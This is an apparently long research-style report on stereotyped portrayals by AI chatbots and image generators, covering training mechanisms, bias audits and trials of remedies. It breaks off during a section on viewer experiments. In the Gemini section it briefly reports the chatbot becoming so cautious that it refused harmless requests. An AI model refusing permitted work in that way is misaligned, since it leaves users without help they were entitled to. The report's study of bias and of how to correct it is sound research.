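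*Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) uses "representativeness" in a different sense, to mean how much of a stereotype concerns a subject such as warmth or competence. ChatGPT's negative associations about warmth were more prominent for "welfare recipients" than for "unemployed" people. This comparison doesn't address the race of recipients or test the theory.

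### Preference training

Chatbots that write about too many female lawyers need a mechanism that can move a share past 50%. Preference training can do this. In its standard form, the developer raises the average reward a model's answers receive while penalising it for moving too far from its previous behaviour. A number β sets the size of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof that the best possible model satisfies:

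new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(reward/β)

Raising an answer's probability brings in more of its reward, but each further increase adds a larger penalty. At the optimum, the two balance for every answer. The logarithm of an answer's new probability then equals the logarithm of its old probability plus reward/β and a constant, where β is the penalty's weight. Training therefore multiplies the odds between two kinds of answer by exp(reward difference/β). If β is 0.1 and stories with a female lawyer score only 0.11 more than those with a male one, the odds of a female lawyer roughly triple.

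Post-training as a whole multiplied the odds of a female character by 3.14 in OLMo 3. Applying that number to three jobs gives:

| Women's share before | Odds before | Odds × 3.14 | Women's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 34% | 0.52 | 1.62 | 62% |
| 90% | 9 | 28.3 | 97% |

Women's share rises everywhere, but the jobs stay in the same order. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in chatbots' stories.

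The table only illustrates the formula and doesn't show the effect of preference training on OLMo 3. Most of the increase came earlier, from training on example answers. The formula doesn't apply to that stage because the model learns by imitating the answers. Preference training multiplied the odds by only about 1.2 (2.77/2.31), which would raise a 34% share to 38%. The formula doesn't apply to the last stage, training on rewarded tasks, either, because that stage had no penalty for moving away from the earlier model.

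Preference training had a larger effect on the older OLMo 7B, but the effect varied by job. The figures from Thaler and colleagues imply that it multiplied the odds that the model wrote about a woman by about 2.7 in legal jobs and 1.4 in construction. If training rewarded writing about a woman, the reward must have varied by job too. When the reward varies, the formula no longer guarantees that jobs stay in order.

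Raters don't have to prefer women consciously for such a reward to exist. They might prefer longer or warmer stories that happen to be about women more often. But their best-documented preference should have the opposite effect on female judges. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, compared 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and found that the raters gave higher scores for helpfulness to answers a base model considered more typical. If the reward includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of the old probability, the formula becomes:

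new probability is proportional to (old probability)^γ × exp(remaining reward/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

(This γ is unrelated to the one for political parties.) A preference for typical answers therefore sharpens the output as a lower temperature would, with γ in place of 1/*T*. If γ is 2, the share of female judges falls from 34% to 21%. On its own, this preference would make a chatbot portray judges as male more often than its base model does.

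The two effects can occur together. Suppose training squares the odds and also multiplies them by 6.1. A share of 34% still ends up at 62%, but 5% falls to 2%, and 90% rises to 99.8%. This resembles the chatbots' stories more closely than tripling the odds does, because the most male jobs stay male while traditionally female ones become almost entirely female. These numbers are invented, and many other combinations would fit as well.

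Research on how post-training reduces variety gives some support to the sharpening part. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, generated 16 answers to each prompt with different versions of OLMo 3 and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. In the ordinary chatbot version, training on example answers removed 38% of the base model's variety, preference training removed another 23%, and training on rewarded tasks another 5%. In a version trained to reason before answering, training on example answers alone removed 62%, probably because the examples came from only two other models. The finished models wrote better stories than the base model in over 97% of comparisons, but their stories were much more alike.

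These results make it harder to blame preference training alone. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites other work in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it, so which stage reduces variety seems to depend on the data. It also cites a study that traced a stock story about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one model's post-training data. A tendency to make characters female might come from a similarly small set of stories.

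Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3's stories about workers became more varied after post-training when the prompt didn't specify the worker's sex, so the model did not lose variety on every task. They used different prompts and measured variety differently from Karouzos and colleagues, which may explain why their results differ. A chatbot that gives similar answers to other questions may therefore still portray workers in varied ways.

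### Matching the mechanisms to the audits

The table shows whether each mechanism could produce some of the main results if the model had learned the real share correctly. "Extra reward for women" means the kind of reward that multiplies the odds of a female character.

| Result | Sharpening | Distinctiveness | Extra reward for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion: female judges, 34% to 3% | Yes | Yes | No |
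| Runway Gen-4: both male and female majorities exaggerated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stable Diffusion XL: no White people at social services | No | Yes | Not relevant |
| GPT-4o: men with heart attacks, 61% to 93% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chatbots in 2024 and 2025: most lawyers women | No | No | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion XL: female hair stylists, 92% to 31% | No | No | No |
| GPT-4: men with heart failure, 50% to 90% | No | No | No |

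Majority choice is the extreme case of sharpening, so it fits the same results only where a group almost disappears. In the OLMo 7B base model's stories about legal workers, a sizeable minority remains, so majority choice fits poorly.

The results for hair stylists and heart failure patients suggest that the starting assumption is wrong for some subjects. If Stable Diffusion XL had learned from its training pictures that 40% of hair stylists are women, sharpening equivalent to *T* = 0.5 would have reduced that share to 31%, which matches its output. Skewed data and a mechanism that exaggerates the skew can together reverse a real majority, which neither sharpening nor distinctiveness could do alone.

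Anyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion could test whether guidance causes the exaggeration for judges by running Bloomberg's prompt at several guidance scales, including 1, which turns guidance off. If women made up about 34% of the images without guidance and their share fell towards 3% as the scale rose, guidance would be responsible for most of the gap. If their share were already near 3% without guidance, the cause would have to be in the training data or in what the model learned from it.

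## Effects on the people described and on readers and viewers

An output audit can show that a model portrays most lawyers as women or most lupus patients as Black, but not whether the model treats actual lawyers or patients differently, or whether people who see the output come to believe it. Researchers study differences in treatment with paired tests and other controlled comparisons of a model's answers. Measuring the effect on beliefs requires experiments on people.

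### Bias benchmarks and forced choices

One common test for stereotypes is the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a hand-built set of questions about people from different groups. In an example that Eloundou and colleagues quote, an Asian man has been caught with heroin and a Black man is there as his drug counsellor, and the model must say which of them uses drugs. Other BBQ questions leave out the facts needed to answer them, and the correct answer is that there isn't enough information.

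Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that GPT-4 avoided choosing between groups on 98% of ambiguous questions and treated groups almost alike in 70 yes-or-no decisions. The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other chatbots, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, two tests that made it harder to avoid choosing. The main round ran from March to May 2024 and covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

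In the word association test, the chatbot gets a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two group labels after each. The score is:

bias = (share of the first group's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of the second group's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

A score of 0 means no bias, and a score of 1 means that every word went to the group the stereotype links it with. In one run, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to girls were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it gave to boys were sciences by the researchers' count, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When it had to write "black" or "white" after each of 16 words, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Across the eight chatbots, 19 of the 21 stereotypes showed up.

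A chatbot that leans only slightly towards one label for each word, but always writes the likelier label, will score 1, so a score of 1 doesn't mean that the association is as strong as it could be. Always choosing the likelier option can also remove women from a list of judges. The colour words may also raise the score, since English uses "black" for gloomy things that have nothing to do with race. The bias was smaller when the test used African names instead.

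In the second test, the chatbots had to make decisions. In one version, the chatbot wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then had to choose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. GPT-4 also tended to recommend applicants with White names for executive jobs and those with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status ones. Decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word lists. The chatbots refused to decide in about 20% of cases.

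The word lists partly predicted GPT-4's decisions. When it did both tasks in a row, each one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68. If the chance of a biased decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1. But GPT-4 still had its word list in its context when it made the decision, so it may have been staying consistent with what it had just written.

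Much of the bias depended on having two people compete for two roles. GPT-4's answers were quite different when Bai and colleagues described only one person and asked for a yes or no. The table shows how often it approved, assuming the paper's "yes-to-no ratio" is the share of yes answers, as its discussion implies.

| Person described | Favourable role | Unfavourable role |
|---|---|---|
| From a marginalised group | 97% | 85% |
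| From another group | 93% | 59% |

Both groups nearly always got the favourable role. The remaining bias was in the unfavourable role, which GPT-4 was much more likely to give to people from marginalised groups.

A request for a story about a judge is closer to the forced choice than to BBQ, because a chatbot writing about a named character has to decide who the judge is, while BBQ lets it answer that it doesn't know. A good BBQ score is therefore a poor guide to how many of a chatbot's fictional judges will be women.

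### Names and dialect

Newer models' answers still vary with a person's name, but mostly by small amounts. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. He wrote 211 short biographical texts and inserted one of 200 first names typical of Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans. The models then gave about four million answers to 39 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was intelligent, aggressive or poor.

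The share of yes answers for "aggressive" was 1.2 percentage points higher with Black names than with White names, and the share for "self-disciplined" was 6 points lower. Hispanic names raised the share for "poor" by 2.2 points. Asian names raised the share for "intelligent" by 4.3 points and lowered the share for "confident" by 3.6.

Törnberg emphasises that the models were consistent with one another, and that 18 of the 19, for example, rated people with Black names as more aggressive. But only one of those 18 differences was statistically significant on its own, and only 116 of the 2,964 comparisons across all models, groups and questions were significant. The models were also given the same texts and were probably trained on much of the same web data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be. The pattern looks real, but for most traits changing the name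 would alter only a few answers in a hundred.

Dialect had a far larger effect. Törnberg wrote 35 short texts in both Standard American English and African American English, keeping the content the same. The table shows the average change when the text was in African American English.

| Judgement | Change in yes answers | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
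| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The two largest gaps are the hardest to interpret. Törnberg argues that nothing in the dialect itself justifies them, because African American English follows its own consistent rules. That is true, but whether a text sounds "professional" depends partly on social convention, and some of the features he added, such as "ain't" and dropping the "g" from "-ing", also make Standard English sound informal. Informality is a much weaker reason for rating someone as less intelligent than for rating their writing as less professional. A third version in casual Standard English would help to separate the effect of dialect from that of informality.

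The models mostly ran at a temperature of 0, a setting at which a model always gives its more likely answer. A text that lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49% therefore changes the answer, while a drop from 95% to 60% doesn't. This means the gaps reflect changed answers, not how far the probabilities moved. Most of the dialect questions also used only 15 texts, so different wording could change the exact figures.

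### Who benefits in hiring tests

Hiring experiments have produced conflicting results about which applicants models favour, and about whether they favour anyone. The last row of the table comes from *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026), which tested three small open models on 111 résumés for an IT job, changing the names.

| Experiment | Models | Decision | Favoured group |
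|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-4 | Which of two people gets the executive job and which the secretarial one | White names |
| Törnberg, names | 19 models | Whether one person is hireable | Black names by 3 points, Arab names by 8 |
| Törnberg, dialect | The same 19 models | Whether one person is hireable | Standard English by 31 points |
| Fuentes and Mueller | Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B | Whether to hire one applicant | No clear difference |

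Törnberg's result for names contrasts with the behavior of human employers, who call back fewer applicants with minority names. He suggests that because a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily" is easy to spot, developers have trained this bias out of their models and slightly overcorrected. Dialect bias is harder to check for, which could explain why the models still penalize dialect. He did not compare the models with versions from before post-training, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

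The form of the question could also explain some of the disagreement. When Bai and colleagues described one person at a time, GPT-4 approved people from marginalised groups for favourable roles slightly more often than others, which is closer to Törnberg's result than to the result of their own forced-choice test. An employer using a model to check applicants separately might therefore see a small advantage for minority applicants, but might see the reverse when using it to compare two finalists. The models also differ in age by about two years, and no experiment in the table tested the newest ones with both kinds of question.

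Fuentes and Mueller found no clear difference, but their models may still have been biased. Gemma 2 9B recommended hiring 78.4% of the applicants with Black names and the same share of those with White names. But each group of names had only 111 résumés, which leaves a margin of error of up to 9 points either way, so the test could easily have missed a 3-point gap like Törnberg's. Llama 3 8B recommended hiring about 95% of all applicants, which left little room for a gap in either direction.

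### Real requests under different names

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether a chatbot treats its own users differently depending on their names. ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier conversations, and at the time of the study it had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

The researchers took the first message from real conversations and had six OpenAI models answer it again with different names stored for the user. GPT-4o then read pairs of answers, without knowing which name had produced which, and judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. This let the researchers study private conversations without reading them. About a million prompts were sorted, and roughly a third fitted one of 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter.

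A harmful pair can come up by chance, so the score subtracts pairs that go the other way. One user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a woman gets the education answer with probability *a* and a man gets it with probability *b*. The net rate of stereotyped pairs is:

*a*(1 − *b*) − *b*(1 − *a*) = *a* − *b*

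About 5% of the answers were about education when the name was Anthony, compared with about half when it was Ashley. If the judge counts every such pair as harmful, the net rate for this prompt is around 45%.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports an overall harmful-stereotype rate of around 0.1%, rising to around 1% in some areas for older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rates, and the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Story writing had the highest rate of any task. Answers were equally accurate and equally good overall whatever the user's name.

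ChatGPT has the user's name in about 150,000 of every million chats. If the 0.1% rate applies to all of these, swapping in a name of the other gender would expose a harmful stereotype in about 150 of them, after subtracting the reverse cases. The risk to any one user is small, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would still produce many such cases.

The low rate is weak evidence of how ChatGPT portrays judges, since the rate would be zero if every user got a story with a male judge. The study also changed only the user's name, not the message. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that people from different groups write differently and ask about different things. Törnberg's results suggest that these differences could matter more than the name, although his models rated texts rather than replying to the people who wrote them.

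GPT-4o's judgements about gender stereotypes are more trustworthy than its judgements about racial ones. People recruited online rated some of the same pairs, and GPT-4o's judgements of the direction of the stereotype matched theirs 90% of the time for gender, 74% for comparisons between White and Black names, 68% for Asian names and 42% for Hispanic names. OpenAI reports fewer harmful stereotypes for race than for gender, but that could be because GPT-4o misses what people see as racial stereotypes.

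OpenAI has since added a harder version of the test to its routine checks. Its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report published with the model) describes more than 600 prompts, such as a request for a fairy tale from a user who has just given a name. OpenAI chose prompts on which the older GPT-4o-mini had often shown bias. It estimates that they are about ten times as difficult as ordinary use, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the rate of bias for ordinary users.

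Choosing the prompts this way probably makes newer models look better than they are. Some prompts will be on the list because of quirks that only GPT-4o-mini had, so almost any other model would do better on them, even one with just as many biases on other prompts. Dividing by ten also assumes that the hard prompts are harder than ordinary ones by the same factor for GPT-5.6 as for GPT-4o-mini. A fresh sample of ordinary requests would better show whether the rate has fallen.

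Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 also covers bias, among several kinds of safety test. It describes the results of the whole group of tests as mixed compared with the previous version, which doesn't show whether bias rose or fell.

### Associations inside the model

A model might also hold an association that its answers don't reveal. Fuentes and Mueller looked for one in the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. They averaged these numbers over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", did the same for sentences by beginners, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, ***e***, is a direction that should point from novice to expert. For any prompt with internal numbers ***h***, the expertise score is:

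*E* = ***h*** · ***e*** / |***e***|

The higher the score, the more the model's internal state resembles its state for an expert.

To check that the direction affects behaviour, the researchers added it to or subtracted it from a model's internal numbers. In the hiring task, Gemma 2 2B normally accepted about 50% of applicants. Adding the direction raised the acceptance rate to 75%, and subtracting it reduced the rate to 25%. The direction is a less convincing measure of competence in Llama 3 8B, where rejected applicants often had higher scores than accepted ones.

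The researchers then used 2,000 work questions from 20 professions and added a sentence such as "For reference, I'm a woman". The internal scores varied with race, gender and income, but the differences didn't simply follow the stereotype that White men are the experts. Gemma 2 2B had higher scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma 2 9B had high scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users, and considerably lower scores for White men.

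Fuentes and Mueller measured how difficult the models' answers were to read, using sentence length, word length and the share of uncommon words. Users' race and gender made little difference, but users who gave a high income got more complex answers than those who gave a low one. Someone who mentions being poor may therefore get a simpler answer to the same professional question, which some people would find helpful and others condescending.

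The lack of a difference in reading difficulty doesn't show that the answers were the same. A model could recommend nursing to a woman and surgery to a man in equally difficult prose. Comparing the advice itself might have revealed such bias.

The hiring task gives even less support to the idea of a hidden bias. The paper's appendix reports no significant differences by race or gender in either internal signals or hiring rates, although the internal signals did differ according to the main text. For Gemma 2 9B, average expertise scores were between 67.0 and 67.3 for all four combinations of race and gender. Fuentes and Mueller show that an internal signal of expertise can change a model's decisions, but not that it leads these models to treat Black or female applicants differently.

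### What readers and viewers take away

Several pictures of judges might reveal a skew that one picture can't. The chance that ten pictures all show men is about 1.6% for a generator that matches the real share of male judges, and 74% for the version of Stable Diffusion that Bloomberg tested.

Someone who sees ten AI-generated pictures of judges, all men, might become suspicious if they know that a third of US judges are women. Otherwise, they might treat the pictures as information about who becomes a judge. Chatbot stories raise the same problem, and different readers may also see different characters. OpenAI found that users with female-sounding names got stories with female main characters more often, and it considers individual users unlikely to notice the pattern.

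Researchers can test whether viewers absorb the skew by randomly assigning some people to see a lopsided set of pictures and others a realistic one, then asking both groups the same questions. Random assignment matters because people normally choose what they look at. Gilens's survey showed that Americans greatly overestimated the Black share of the poor, which news coverage also exaggerated, but a survey alone can't rule out that they got the idea elsewhere. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, who made the large set of Stable Diffusion XL pictures, also ran survey experiments with viewers, and they state in their paper's title that AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes.

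How much such an influence matters depends on what changes and for how long. Someone who has just seen pictures of 20 male judges may give a lower estimate of the number of female judges, but forget the pictures by the next day. Even a lasting change in the estimate may not affect what the person does. A student could believe that few judges are women and still apply to law school, and a voter could overestimate how many food stamp recipients are Black without changing their mind about the programme. To test for those effects, researchers would have to follow people for months and record the courses they choose or the policies they support. Bai and colleagues, Törnberg and OpenAI's researchers measured only what models produce, so their results don't show whether those effects occur.

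People who never use a chatbot can also absorb a model's stereotypes by reading research. Social scientists increasingly use language models to label large collections of text, for example by marking which messages are angry. Suppose a study compares 1,000 messages in African American English with 1,000 in Standard English, and 20% of each are actually angry. If the labels shift by as much as Törnberg found, the study will report about 35% for the first group and 20% for the second. Researchers usually check a small sample of the labels against human ones. But if only 20 of the 200 messages in that sample are in African American English, the bias will add about three errors, which are easy to mistake for ordinary noise. Readers of the published study would then wrongly conclude that Black Americans write angrier messages.

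## Trials of remedies

Developers can try to correct skewed portrayals by changing the training data, the prompt, the model's internals or how the model chooses its output. Researchers have tested these remedies most directly on image generators, because they can run the same prompt before and after a change and count who appears.

### Filtering and reweighting pictures

Filtering training data can make a skew worse. Before OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, it used software to remove violent and sexual pictures from a collection of hundreds of millions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one trained on the full collection and the other on the filtered one. For the prompt "a ceo", the first generated more pictures of men than of women, and the second generated almost only pictures of men.

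OpenAI suspected that web pictures show women in sexual contexts more often than men, or that the filtering software was biased. Either would make the filter discard more pictures of women than of men. Consistent with this, filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent.

Those percentages look too small to explain the drop in women among the generated CEOs. If women were 30% of the CEOs before filtering, removing 14% of the women and 6% of the men would still leave 28%. The filter may have removed a much larger share of pictures of women in business than of women in general, or GLIDE may have exaggerated a small change. OpenAI doesn't say how many pictures of CEOs it generated, so the drop could also look larger than it was because the sample was small.

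To undo the effect, OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more influence in training. A small program learned to guess whether a picture came from the full collection or the filtered one, and its guess set the weight:

weight = P(full | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the program gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the full collection, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the picture counts as if it appeared four times. This weighting restores influence to the kinds of pictures that the filter had made rarer. With the weights applied, "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original frequencies, and the retrained generator behaved much more like the unfiltered one.

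The weighting corrected only the imbalance that the filter had added. The unfiltered version also drew mostly men as CEOs, and OpenAI set that problem aside. In principle, weights could also correct imbalances in the original data. If women were 10% of the training pictures of judges and the target was 34%, each picture of a woman would need (0.34/0.66)/(0.10/0.90) = 4.6 times the weight of each picture of a man. But a weight acts like extra copies, and OpenAI found that its generators sometimes reproduced pictures that had many near-copies in the training data. A weight of 4.6 may be harmless, but a group with only a handful of pictures would need a far larger weight, which might lead the generator to reproduce those pictures.

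For the next generator, DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and relied more on narrow ones aimed at the worst material. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the looser filters reduced the bias against women. Open image collections have a similar problem. LAION used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to decide which web pictures to keep, and *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that nobody had worked out exactly how such filtering changes the mix of people.

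Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, raise a more practical objection to fixing the data. Each definition of fairness would need its own dataset and its own trained model, which is very expensive for a developer and impossible for most users.

### Rewriting the prompt

In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL·E 2 handled requests for a person, such as a firefighter, that didn't specify race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but it gives no starting figure. If the 12 compares the shares of users who said this before and after the change, the earlier share was at most about 8%, and the later share could be anywhere from a few per cent to nearly 100%.

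The announcement didn't explain the technique, so users worked it out. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got an image of a Black woman holding a sign that said "BLACK". The system had apparently added the word to the end of his prompt. A spokesperson then told New Scientist that OpenAI added a race and gender to such prompts "with weights based on the world's population" (*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts*, 2022).

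If the generator's images always matched the added word, about half of its judges would be women, compared with 34% in the United States. About half of its receptionists would also be women, though the real share is around 90%. A rule like this can remove a stereotype about judges, but it also removes the real gender differences between jobs. Such a rule may explain why DALL·E 2 showed a mix of races when PetaPixel gave it the Washington Post's social services prompt in 2023.

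Prompt rewriting became more elaborate with DALL·E 3, as ChatGPT expanded short requests into detailed descriptions for the image generator. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly White, young and female, so OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to describe people more diversely when the user did not specify the details.

OpenAI scored several versions of this system on how well they did what the company wanted. The scores are useful only for comparing these versions with each other.

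| Instructions to ChatGPT | Second rewriting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 60.8 |
| Original | GPT-4 | 71.6 |
| Revised for diversity | None | 64.0 |
| Revised for diversity | GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| Revised for diversity | Specially trained GPT-3.5 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. This version achieved about a fifth of the best version's improvement. Most of the gain would have come from having another model rewrite the prompt again, which makes users wait longer for a picture.

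Rewriting also caused new errors. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human. Descriptions could also spill over from one person to another. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian but didn't give the race of the violinist next to him, the violinist tended to look Asian too. The word "African" didn't have this effect.

Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, found that a small change in wording could determine whether the rewritten prompt mentioned diversity. When they asked DALL·E 3 for "a group of rich people" in the spring of 2024, the rewritten prompt began with "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but when they asked for just "rich people", it didn't mention diversity. Even when they asked for "a group of rich people", slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed any variety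 in skin tone.

They also asked for "a successful person" 20 times and got what looked like a young White man every time. With only 20 pictures, the system could still draw someone else up to about 14% of the time. But the same system had drawn mostly women in OpenAI's early trial, and Weinmann and colleagues later found that how often it drew women depended on the wording. The rewritten prompts for "a successful person" added a tailored suit and an office tower but no race, gender or age, so those came from the image generator.

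AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki tested a stricter kind of prompt rewriting in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. GPT-4 checked whether a prompt for Stable Diffusion XL mentioned a profession, a gender, or a country, nationality or race. If the gender or race was missing, the system added one at random. This greatly reduced both gender and racial skew. Checking for a country could keep the system from assigning an arbitrary race to German soldiers, but it might also leave a prompt for "an American judge" uncorrected.

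### Gemini's historical pictures

Corrections for stereotypes can go too far. In February 2024, users found that Google's chatbot Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. People also criticized Meta's image generator, Imagine, for doing the same with the founders of the United States.

Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explains on Google's behalf that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone in any country might ask for football players or a person walking a dog. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan also reports a separate problem, that Gemini had become so cautious it refused some harmless requests.

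Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, doesn't say whether the tuning rewrote prompts, retrained the generator or did both, and he gives no error rates. The episode is therefore good evidence that a correction can produce false history, but it doesn't establish which technique was to blame. Any method that checks only whether a prompt specifies race or gender will be prone to this error. The prompt "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't specify a race, but history makes some races much more likely than others. Baum and Villasenor point out that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo also need different mixes of people, even if neither prompt mentions ethnicity.

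### Steering a generator as it draws

Fair Diffusion intervenes while the picture forms, without changing the prompt or the trained network. A user or developer lists in advance the terms that need correcting. If the prompt contains a listed term, such as "firefighter", the system makes a random choice, such as a fair coin toss, between two directions. It then pushes each noise-removal step either towards "female person" and away from "male person" or the reverse, in addition to applying the generator's ordinary guidance.

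Friedrich and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 150 occupations. Their target was 50% women, and they accepted 46% to 54%. The median fell within that range for both the mostly male occupations and the mostly female ones. Some individual occupations still fell outside it, including "dishwasher", for which the generator often produced images of the machine.

The method needs no retraining, and changing the coin's odds changes the target ratio, for example to 70/30. Its main weakness is that it doesn't correct for jobs missing from the table. Attempts to steer towards non-binary people gave unreliable results. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also use the same control to make the generator more biased on purpose. *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (2026) addresses the problem for generators that work without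 a prompt.

### Retraining towards a chosen mix

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, built the target into the generator itself. Their training for gender repeats these steps:

1. The generator makes 24 pictures for a prompt that starts with "a photo of the face of a" and then names an occupation.
2. A classifier estimates the probability that each face is a man's or a woman's.
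3. The program works out which faces would have to change for the batch to match the target with the least total change.
4. Training adjusts the generator to make those changes, with penalties for altering the rest of the picture or making a face look unreal.

If nine of ten faces look male and the target is an even split, the program will tend to change the four that the classifier scores as least clearly male. The usual way of calculating the adjustments breaks down over many noise-removal steps, because small effects multiply from one step to the next. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each step as independent of the others.

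Researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. Their score is the gap between the shares of men and women in each job's images, averaged over the 50 jobs, so 0 means an even split and 1 means every job is shown with only one sex. The table compares their method with earlier ones and also gives each score as the average share of the larger group.

| Method | What it changes | Score | Larger group |
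|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.67 | 84% |
| debiasVL | Removes gender from the prompt's internal representation | 0.98 | 99% |
| Unified Concept Editing | Edits some of the network's weights | 0.59 | 80% |
| Ethical Intervention | Adds a sentence about equality to the prompt | 0.56 | 78% |
| Concept Algebra | Removes gender from the noise predictions | 0.47 | 74% |
| Shen and colleagues | Retrains the part that reads the prompt | 0.23 | 62% |

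With only 60 pictures per job, a perfectly balanced generator would still score about 0.10 by chance, so the score of 0.23 is closer to balanced than it looks.

DebiasVL helped one version of Stable Diffusion and made another worse, and which version it helped depended on the method's list of training jobs. With the prompt "A photo of a" followed by the job, and the original list, it improved the score of version 2.1 from 0.66 to 0.52 but worsened that of version 1.5 from 0.61 to 0.92. With Shen and colleagues' longer list, version 1.5 improved to 0.38 and version 2.1 worsened to 0.78. A developer who tested only one of these combinations could have released a fix that made the problem worse in another.

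Their own method took about 48 hours on eight Nvidia A100s, a type of processor for AI training. A much smaller change, learning five artificial "words" to put in front of each prompt, scored almost as well, at 0.24. Retraining the network that generates the images scored 0.22, but some of the gain was false because that version had partly learned to produce faces that the classifier labeled as one sex and the lead researcher saw as the other. Training against a classifier can produce images that it mislabels, so people should check some of the results.

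The correction worked unevenly on prompts that didn't follow the training pattern. The score for "A chef in a white coat leans on a table" fell from 0.84 to 0.03, but the score for "portrait of a flamenco dancer" fell only from 0.76 to 0.59. In images from a small set of general prompts, the lead researcher noticed noisier cartoons, some unnatural skin and a poorer likeness of Snoop Dogg.

Correcting one trait disturbed others. When Shen and colleagues balanced only race, the gender score rose from 0.67 to 0.74. When they balanced race and gender together, the share of older people in the pictures fell from 20.2% to 14.7%. They could prevent this drop by adding age to the target only because they had measured age.

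AlDahoul and colleagues used a simpler method. They had Stable Diffusion XL draw people in 21 professions for each of 12 combinations of race and gender, then trained a separate add-on for the generator on each combination's pictures. For each new picture, the system picks one of the 12 add-ons at random, with probabilities the user sets. In tests with equal probabilities, the spread in men's and women's shares across 16 prompts fell from 40.3 points to 2.7. The prompts included jobs and traits, such as "intelligent", that weren't in the training set.

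For the trait "poor", most of the 10,000 pictures from the ordinary generator showed Black people, as the Washington Post had found with a few pictures from the same model. After the correction, each of the six racial groups made up about 17% of the pictures, which for White people is still well below their real share of food stamp recipients. At that rate, a set of seven pictures would include no White people more than a quarter of the time, so someone repeating the Post's test on a corrected generator could still report the same finding.

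An even mix of races doesn't guarantee variety within each race. Stable Diffusion XL drew Middle Eastern men as almost uniformly bearded and brown-skinned, and the 12 add-ons learned from pictures it had generated. AlDahoul and colleagues therefore trained another version on real photographs from Flickr. The average similarity between Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41 on their measure, where 1 means identical.

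### What viewers learned from corrected pictures

AlDahoul and colleagues also tested whether such corrections affect people who see the pictures. In one experiment, they showed US participants six AI-generated pictures of accountants, mathematicians or tailors. Some participants saw six men, and others saw three men and three women. They then estimated what percentage of Americans in that job are men, as did a separate group that saw no pictures.

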